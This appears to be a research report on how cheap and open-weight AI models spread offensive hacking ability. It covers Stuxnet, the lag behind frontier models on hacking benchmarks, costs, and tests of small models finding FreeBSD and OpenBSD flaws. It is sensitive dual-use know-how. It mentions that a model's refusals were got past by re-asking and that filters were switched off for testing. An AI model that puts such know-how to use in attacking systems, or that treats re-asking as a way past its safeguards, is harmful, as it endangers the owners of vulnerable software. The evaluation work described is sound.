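Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was also software, but hardly anyone could reuse the code that sabotaged its target. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant by tampering with the controllers that ran them. It did this only when it found a control system that matched the plant's. Max Smeets, who studies military hacking at ETH Zurich, says in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that the United States and Israel, the alleged makers, mapped the plant and built a copy of it with centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya to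 test the code. That took nuclear scientists as well as hackers. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic also gathered intelligence for the operation.

The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. If all of that went on Stuxnet, each centrifuge cost about $300,000 to break, but the money probably paid for other projects too. In an exchange with Lucas Kello, Lindsay argues that the sum is too low because it leaves out the staff and equipment that the American and Israeli agencies already had. He thinks the case is evidence against the idea that computer attacks favour the weak. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, Kello accepts that the high cost of a high-impact operation limits what weak states and private groups can gain,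 but denies that this gives defenders the advantage.

A cruder attack than Stuxnet might have been much cheaper. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013) quotes an analyst who estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the sabotage, because the makers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. He concludes that future attacks on industrial machinery may not need a state behind them. He is estimating as an outsider, and he assumes that an attacker who didn't care about hiding could still get in and understand the plant.

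Stuxnet also lost value once people knew about it. Iranian engineers had blamed themselves for the failures, and some lost their jobs. Smeets says that if anyone tried the same thing now, the Iranians would suspect a computer attack at once. Lindsay adds that security experts around the world gave Iran free advice and patches after the discovery.

### Why so few states can do it

Smeets reports that more than 40 states have set up military cyber commands, but only a few actively conduct operations. *No shortcuts* (Nakayama, 2023), a review of Smeets's book of the same name, lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples. Smeets divides what a cyber force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and thinks people matter most. Besides hackers, a force employs linguists, analysts who know the target country, lawyers and strategists. It has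 to map networks to find targets, and it needs a cyber range to test its tools. Smeets cites the security expert Dan Geer's view that it is harder to know what a tool will encounter inside a network, and how to handle it, than to find a flaw to exploit.

Many of the barriers Smeets describes apply only to governments. A criminal gang has no lawyers approving its targets and no foreign policy to serve, and it can choose victims whose systems it already understands. The barriers are therefore good evidence that a cheap model wouldn't let a small state build something like Stuxnet, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't help a gang with extortion.

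Smeets also thinks that people exaggerate the importance of secret flaws. Attackers can do well with publicly known flaws because repairs take time. Developers of industrial control software take 150 days on average to produce a patch, and owners can take a long time to install it. In December 2016 the Russian hacking group Sandworm cut off power to part of Ukraine with the help of a known vulnerability in Siemens protective equipment. A model that could turn published flaws into working exploits would let more people take advantage of that delay, even if it never discovered new flaws.

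### Where model weights fit

Drones, exploits and model weights spread under different constraints. The table lists EternalBlue and Stuxnet separately because software that is free to copy can still be expensive to use.

| | Attack drone | EternalBlue | Stuxnet | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Up to tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, but of little use elsewhere | Almost nothing |
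| Cost of each use | The drone itself | Almost nothing | Years of preparation for one plant | Computing time, plus checking the results |
| Materials | Engines, electronics, explosives | An ordinary computer | A replica of the plant for testing | Data-centre chips for the largest models, owned or rented |
| Skill and organisation | Factories, launch crews, target intelligence | A small team able to adapt it | Hackers, nuclear scientists, spies | Little for simple requests, much more for a hard attack |
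| What reduces its value | Better air defences | A patch, once owners install it | Discovery, then patches | Better-defended targets; no patch can reach the model |
| Recall | Possible in part, by seizing stocks or cutting off parts | Impossible after the leak | Impossible once others have copies | Impossible |

Anyone can copy open model weights as freely as they could copy EternalBlue after it leaked. Running a model takes much more hardware than running an exploit, but attackers can rent that hardware and pay for it as they use it, whereas a drone factory has to be built before it can produce anything.

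Model weights also become less useful in a different way from exploits. After Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue, every owner who installed the patch made the exploit less useful. No one can remotely patch a downloaded model, and if owners fix one software flaw, the model's user can search for another. Defenders can still make a downloaded model less useful to attackers by searching for flaws first with a stronger model, but this protects well-maintained software much better than a hospital's old equipment, which may no longer get patches.

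Comparing cheap models with drones is likely to exaggerate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. A drone that gets through does its damage without further help, but a model's answer usually does nothing until a person or a harness acts on it, and Smeets's list shows how much else a serious operation can require. Drones are also more effective when they arrive together, as in the salvo model, while a model that can't understand a flaw will still fail after a thousand attempts. Air defences have to stop each drone separately, whereas one software patch can protect every computer that installs it.

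A state that wants thousands of drones has to build or buy each one. Its enemies can bomb the factory, intercept the shipment or block the sale of engines. A downloaded model needs no factory or shipment. An attacker can run the same copy a million times from a country that won't extradite, and can improve it later with a better harness. Anyone judging by the history of drones would therefore underestimate how fast weights spread and how hard that spread is to interrupt.

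### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a dangerous capability can also help the people who defend against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publication is likely to help defenders more than attackers. The paper responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model. OpenAI had held back the largest version in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that openness makes everyone safer, as it often does when researchers publish flaws in software.

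Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument depends on facts about software that often don't hold elsewhere. Attackers gain less from a publication if they would soon have had the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. Defenders gain more if a good remedy exists, if many people will work on it, and if it can spread cheaply. Software flaws meet all these conditions, because a developer can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing how to enrich uranium would have been worse still, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

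They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which are harder to fix than code. Their example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to monitor the calls and put up with false alarms. Detection tools can also help forgers. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

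Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. They add that weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. WannaCry's makers were in this zone if they could build a worm but not an exploit as good as the NSA's. An elite agency needs an open-weight model less, and a complete novice may not get much further with one unless somebody else supplies a harness that does the difficult parts. In that case, the zone widens to include people with very little skill.

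The 2020 paper predates models that can find and exploit flaws, and its argument has mixed implications for them. Defenders have better remedies for hacking than for other kinds of misuse, so publishing a model that is good at hacking could help them a great deal. But publishing a flaw shows the developer exactly what to repair, whereas publishing a model only gives everyone the means to look for flaws. Defenders therefore have to find the flaws and install patches before attackers exploit them, and Smeets's figures suggest that operators of industrial equipment will often be too slow. No patch exists for voice fraud, however early the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe put some biological research in the same class, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV.

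## Measurements of lag and price

Published weights spread within hours, so the wait for a free version of a frontier ability depends mostly on how quickly open-weight developers can match it. Researchers measure this lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as well.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this rule to an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Z.ai released it in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. The rule ignores those nine points, because it can time a gap only after an open-weight model has closed it.

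### Averaging over tests and days

One score can be a fluke, so most estimates pool many benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, and a plain average would favour a model tested only on the easy ones. Item response theory, which exam boards use for the same problem, estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance.

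Epoch AI combines benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of it. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This test favors open-weight models, because Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

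Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the stricter rule. It came out on 20 April and scores 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared. Estimates that use only release days, such as yaroslavvb's, therefore measure the lag at its shortest. An attacker can start on any day, so a daily average is more relevant to misuse. The choice of index also affects the result. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* used Epoch AI's index for a release-day comparison, and its graph differs noticeably from one based on Artificial Analysis's index.

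Epoch AI built a separate hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind comes from this index. A single test can give a different estimate. For example, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly equalled it at building complete exploits.

A few of the cyber index's benchmarks allow a model up to 16 tries at each task, while most allow one, and some scores come from companies' reports on their own models. Several older benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly all the points, so an open-weight model can seem to have caught up when it hasn't. Newer, harder tests separate the models again.

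### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI compared open-weight and closed models on its own hacking tests. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Every model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes and working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI rated 18 of the 70 tasks as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten years and 8 for those with more than ten.

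At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", tests whether a model can string such skills together. Experts built a network of about 20 computers in four sections and planted the vulnerabilities that make up a 32-step attack. The model starts inside the network. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier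 of hacking even when it was new.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But a longer lag on networks would be expected, because small differences in success rate at each step compound over a long chain of steps. For an attacker trying to break into a company, the seven-month lag on networks is probably more relevant than the four-month lag on short tasks.

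AISI thinks that its lack of special elicitation probably understated the open-weight models slightly. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly those that involved taking programs apart, and AISI got past this by asking again. A further check, with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, matched the open-weight models with the same closed ones. AISI says the results cover only hacking, and that they can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. (GLM-5.3's exploit results have since suggested that they can repeat at least part of them.)

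### Errors in both directions

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks or accidentally train it on the questions, which inflates its scores. *How far behind are open models* (2026) tested for this by comparing how far open-weight models lagged closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model reached each one. For example, DeepSeek R1 reached several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

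The measured lag could be longer than the real one because some of the "private" benchmarks are partly exposed, and OpenAI has had access to some of the problems in one of them. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, also judged which data points to accept, and the authors overruled it in several cases. But two separate sets of benchmarks gave much the same trend.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42% and 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because it is harder, which leaves stronger models more room to score higher. CAISI belongs to a government that wants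 American models to win, but AISI, which has less at stake, found GLM-5.2 only level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even when Irregular's instructions forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models draw on memorised code too, so it's unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter.

Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The software around a model can matter even more: AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside harnesses raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40%. Several organisations run open-weight models on rented services to keep their tests secret, and a badly configured service can make a model perform worse without the testers noticing.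 CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI (2026), general ability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
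| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Nearly 7 months, and more than 7 |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public and private tests | Various | 4 to 6 months, and 8 to 10 |

The sources also disagree about the trend. AISI found a shorter lag in hacking than it had in 2025. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in general ability than the three months it had estimated for January 2023 to October 2025. *How far behind are open models* reports that the lag was shortest when DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025 and has grown since. Open-weight developers may have caught up faster in hacking than in other subjects, though a nearly saturated benchmark would produce the same pattern.

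### What a lag in months leaves out

An average lag can hide large differences between subjects. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI found that it scored 93% on one set of maths contest problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, it solved 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5 and 47% for the older Opus 4.

The lag can also be measured by the length of the tasks models can complete. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated how long a human expert would need for hacking tasks that models complete half the time. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. So the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can. Raising the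 budget of GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million lengthened its tasks from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain that would otherwise take about ten months of progress. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up the whole lag by paying for more of them. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that this won't work on every task.

When a new frontier model is much more capable than the last, the gap in ability can widen while the lag in time stays short. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in hacking, but GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, the model that GLM-5.2 matched.

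Neither the lag nor the price measures how dangerous an open-weight model is. If neither of two models can write a working exploit, a hospital is no safer when the lag between them is three years than when it is a day. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, a six-month lag means that everyone can have it six months later. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability. Most attackers face those filters, so the open-weight model may be closer to what they can get from a closed one than the lag implies.

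### Prices for the same result

AISI estimated the cost of its runs from the developers' advertised prices. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For Opus, that is less than a dollar per million tokens. An agent rereads its history at each step, and companies usually charge much less for text they have just processed. This is a further reason to think that Breunig's figure of $12,500 for a Mythos Preview run was far too high. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies' services, so the actual bill could differ from its estimate.

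The cost per solved task is a better guide. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper on the network runs but only 45 times cheaper per solved task, so it probably needed about 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5 to do the same work. GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 per network run but 40% as much per solved task, which suggests that it used fewer tokens. These inferences are rough because the proportions of input and output tokens may differ between long runs and short tasks.

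A low price per token doesn't always mean a low cost per task. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, GPT-5-mini was cheaper than DeepSeek V3.1 on 11 of 13 benchmarks, according to Cybernews. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* attributes the difference to retries and tool use. DeepSeek could also take in only 64,000 tokens at once, so it needed extra passes.

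The two agencies reached opposite conclusions about price partly because they compared open-weight models with different closed models. AISI used Anthropic's expensive flagships, while CAISI used a small closed model of similar ability to the open-weight one. Small closed models can still compete with open-weight models on general ability. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026 scores 148.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 from January scores 148.2.

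Measuring how fast the price of a fixed ability falls requires knowing the cheapest model of any kind that could do the job at each date. If the cheapest model that could do AISI's easier tasks in November 2025 was Opus 4.5, the price of those tasks fell by 98% in the five months before V4-Pro came out. If a smaller closed model could already do them, the price fell by less. GLM-5.3 costs 18 times less than Mythos Preview per token read and 28 times less per token written, and had a similar rate of complete exploits on one test.

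### The hardware for a private copy

These prices assume that somebody else runs the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so storing the model takes 20 of them and running it takes more. In practice, an attacker would need three machines with eight chips each. At the rate that Tom's Hardware used for GLM-5.3, renting them would cost about $90 an hour, or nearly $2,200 a day, even when they sat idle.

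Compressing the weights from one byte each to half a byte would halve the memory they need, usually with some loss of quality. For many models, the one-byte version is already compressed from the original. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It used rented H200s and newer Nvidia chips, and saw no significant loss of quality on the tests it ran as a check.

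But an attacker may get some privacy without running a private copy. *How far behind are open models* notes that researchers send private benchmarks to hosting companies that promise not to retain data. Criminals could use the same services at close to the advertised price. This is much cheaper than renting hardware but less private, because the host could still see requests as they arrived and would have some record of who paid.

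### Two effects of cheaper computing

Chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two results. More developers can afford to reach that level (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect). The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they can keep discovering new abilities first while older ones spread.

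Epoch AI's data include an example of the access effect. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, just over a quarter as many, yet scores over 20 points higher on the index. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data.

A simple model of the two effects also predicts a lag. Suppose a rich developer spends k times as much on training as a poor one, and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year for both. The poor developer reaches the rich one's present level after ln k / ln g years. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer that spent a tenth as much would be about two years behind, and would stay that far behind while both kept improving.

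Actual lags can be far shorter than efficiency gains alone would predict. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, just above the 142.0 of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about an eighth as much computation to train. If efficiency triples each year, making up that difference would take nearly two years. The estimates are uncertain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have strengths that the index doesn't measure. But open-weight developers probably had other help, such as published research, tuning to benchmarks, or the closed models themselves.

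### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out how to get such answers from scratch. It could also explain a short lag, since the developer can start as soon as the stronger model goes on sale. It can't remove the lag altogether, because there has to be a stronger model to copy.

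Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips restricted by US export rules, which would be another explanation for its progress. The article doesn't give evidence for either claim. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in the last stage of training, but probably not for much more, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and AISI was already planning to test Kimi K3 in July.

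In The Decoder's view, Kimi K3's test results support the accusation. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but much worse than the leading American models at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who trained a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. If this is right, the filters on a closed model also limit what other models learn from its answers.

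The pattern has other possible causes. Moonshot may have trained little on hacking or tuned its model to general benchmarks. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern in CAISI's tests, where it was six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 is even harder to explain by distillation, because it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits although Anthropic had given only about fifty organisations access to that model. Z.ai might have used outputs from other closed models, but the public versions of those had filters too. Z.ai probably developed much of GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits through its own training. If so, closed developers can't do much to lengthen the lag by blocking hacking requests.

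## Tests of finding software flaws with small models

Lag figures compare the best open-weight models with the frontier, but much smaller models may already be good enough for part of an attacker's work. Stanislav Fort made this case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. He took two of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate its model's abilities, extracted the code containing them and sent it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight.

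One test used a flaw that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years and could give a stranger on the network complete control of a machine. Eight models each received only the faulty function (a self-contained block of code) and a note about its role, and assessed it in a single request. All of them found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, about a thousandth of the price of Mythos Preview's output. It came out months before the flaw became public, so it couldn't have been recalling a published description.

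The other flaw, in OpenBSD, is 27 years old and lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. It is the one antirez thinks a weak model could never understand. Fort gave gpt-oss-120b an A+ for recovering everything essential that Anthropic had published about the flaw. Kimi K2 got an A−, and the other six models ranged from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but concluded here that "the code is robust". The smaller gpt-oss-20b passed an elementary exercise that gpt-oss-120b failed, involving a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Fort concludes that no model is best at security work in general. However, each model had only one try at the OpenBSD code, so some of the variation may be luck.

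### False alarms

Two days later Fort added a test after a reader, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and the model still reported a flaw. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but wrongly reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Three of the others were wrong on the repaired code in all three runs, so a majority vote among their answers would not have helped.

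Sensitivity is the share of flawed code that a test flags, and specificity is the share of sound code that it passes. In Fort's test the sensitivity was 100% and the specificity was 33%. Low specificity matters most when flaws are rare. If a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them have a serious flaw, a test with these rates would flag all ten, along with about 6,700 sound functions. If a person needs half an hour to check each report, checking them all would take more than 3,300 hours.

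| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Checking time per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 10 | About 6,660 | 333 hours |
| 100% | 99% | 10 | About 100 | 5.5 hours |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | About 10 | 1.5 hours |

The model in the bottom row misses half the flaws but still takes by far the least work to use. Even at 99% specificity, ten out of eleven reports are false. The 33% in the top row is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because a newly repaired function still looks a lot like a faulty one, and Fort thinks his prompt nudged the models towards finding flaws. But the internet company Cloudflare found that models asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that false alarms are more common in languages such as C, in which operating systems are mostly written.

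A harness can remove many false alarms by running the program. Memory errors, the kind behind the FreeBSD flaw, are easy to confirm this way because a standard tool detects them as they happen. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own search, reports that all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser with this method were real. Fort's models couldn't run anything, so they couldn't check their findings this way. Mistakes in a website's permissions are harder to confirm because the program doesn't crash when a customer sees someone else's invoice. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), a test on 11 web applications, 86% of the reports from Anthropic's coding agent, which used a closed model, were false.

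Mythos Preview's own false-alarm rate is not well known. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports that Anthropic had them check, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that humans have looked at few of the findings. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring files, and only one was real, according to Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*.

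### Who picked out the code?

The main objection to Fort's test is that he did the hardest part, finding the relevant code, himself. Someone searching for an unknown flaw doesn't know which of several thousand files to open, let alone which function. Fort also gave the models hints, including one that pointed towards the faulty calculation in OpenBSD. He says the results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully automatic search.

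Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models without the hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, asked five models to find the vulnerability in each of the two affected files, with eight runs per model per file. Three of the models were closed (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open. The models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of the 80 runs. When Semgrep supplied just the function, all three closed models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Qwen did so in nearly every run. The OpenBSD function was harder. Opus 4.6 fully explained the flaw in one of eight runs and mostly explained it in the other seven, while Gemini missed it every time.

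Semgrep's headline claim that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" is too strong for the FreeBSD function, where the models fell short only because full marks required a specific detail about the size of the error. The more useful result is that models did worse when given the whole file than when given only the function, and this affected expensive models as much as cheap ones.

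Anthropic also directed Mythos Preview to individual files. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank every file by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the most promising. Another agent discarded trivial findings. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Semgrep's models therefore faced a task fairly close to Mythos Preview's, except that Mythos Preview could run the program and had far more attempts overall. Anthropic doesn't report how often Mythos Preview missed the flaw when it looked at the right file, so its success rate can't be compared with that of Semgrep's models.

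### A harness that reads every file

A week after his first test, Fort replied in *System Over Model* that software can do the isolating. AISLE published nano-analyzer, a simple program that goes through a whole codebase one file at a time. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, looks for flaws, and then tries several times to reject its own findings. The program never runs the code it analyzes. AISLE sells a larger, related product, so Fort's conclusion that the system matters more than the model favors his company's business.

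Three open-weight models were in both the repaired-code test and the new one: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B. Given only the single function, they flagged the FreeBSD flaw in 9 of 9 runs and passed the repaired code in 5 of 9. Inside nano-analyzer, given the full file of 1,653 lines, they flagged the flaw in 6 of 9 and passed the repaired code in 8 of 9. With the harness, the models were somewhat less sensitive but much more specific, though "passed" means only that the scanner didn't report this particular flaw, and it could have raised other false alarms about the same file.

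Fort then used the cheap closed model GPT-5.4 nano to scan the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan produced hundreds of findings, and he examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated with the most confidence, using stronger coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. When Fort later pointed the scanner at the right file, each of the three open-weight models also found the old error in at least two runs out of three. The whole weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100. But Fort left most of the findings unchecked and doesn't claim to have rediscovered the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. He also says the scanner would miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system found in the encryption library OpenSSL.

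In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently reran the scanner on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, using models that fit on one consumer graphics card. With Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, the scanner kept 30 findings, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. With gpt-oss-20b, it kept 21 findings and dropped the FreeBSD flaw in review. Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file containing it, and the finding passed 11 of 14 repeat reviews with gpt-oss-20b.

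Repetition did not reduce the false alarms. Thirty findings in 50 files would mean about 21,000 for the full kernel at that rate, though models probably flag network code more often than most other code. clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4, and in a separate check it kept the famous flaw. Some of the remaining findings were still false. clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building such tools, but published the code and the results of each run.

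*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), AISLE's larger test of the same idea, gave ten cheap models the relevant files for 95 flaws that AISLE's system had previously found in eight projects. The files had a median total of 911 lines, and each model had four passes. The closed GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 of the flaws, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62, and gpt-oss-20b found 40. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and only 31% in C. C is the language of OpenSSL and most operating systems, so cheap models look more useful against ordinary web applications than against the software underneath them.

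Mixing models helped more here than in Epoch AI's maths tests. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. A person would typically have to read three or four findings for each flaw a model rediscovered. Every file in the test contains a known flaw, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the same models would raise over thousands of files without flaws. An AI system had already found the flaws in the test, which should make the scores higher than they would be on a random sample.

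### Stronger models in public harnesses

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, from Vidoc Security, another seller of security software, makes a similar argument with more expensive models. It tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, a free coding agent. The model divided each file into chunks, and a separate agent studied each chunk with access to the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both made only partial progress on two other flaws, in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

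Vidoc Security chose the files by looking up where Anthropic had found flaws, and it doesn't report how many false alarms there were. It says scanning a file cost less than $30. At close to that price, scanning all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost about a million dollars, so a searcher would need a way to rank the files first, as Anthropic did.

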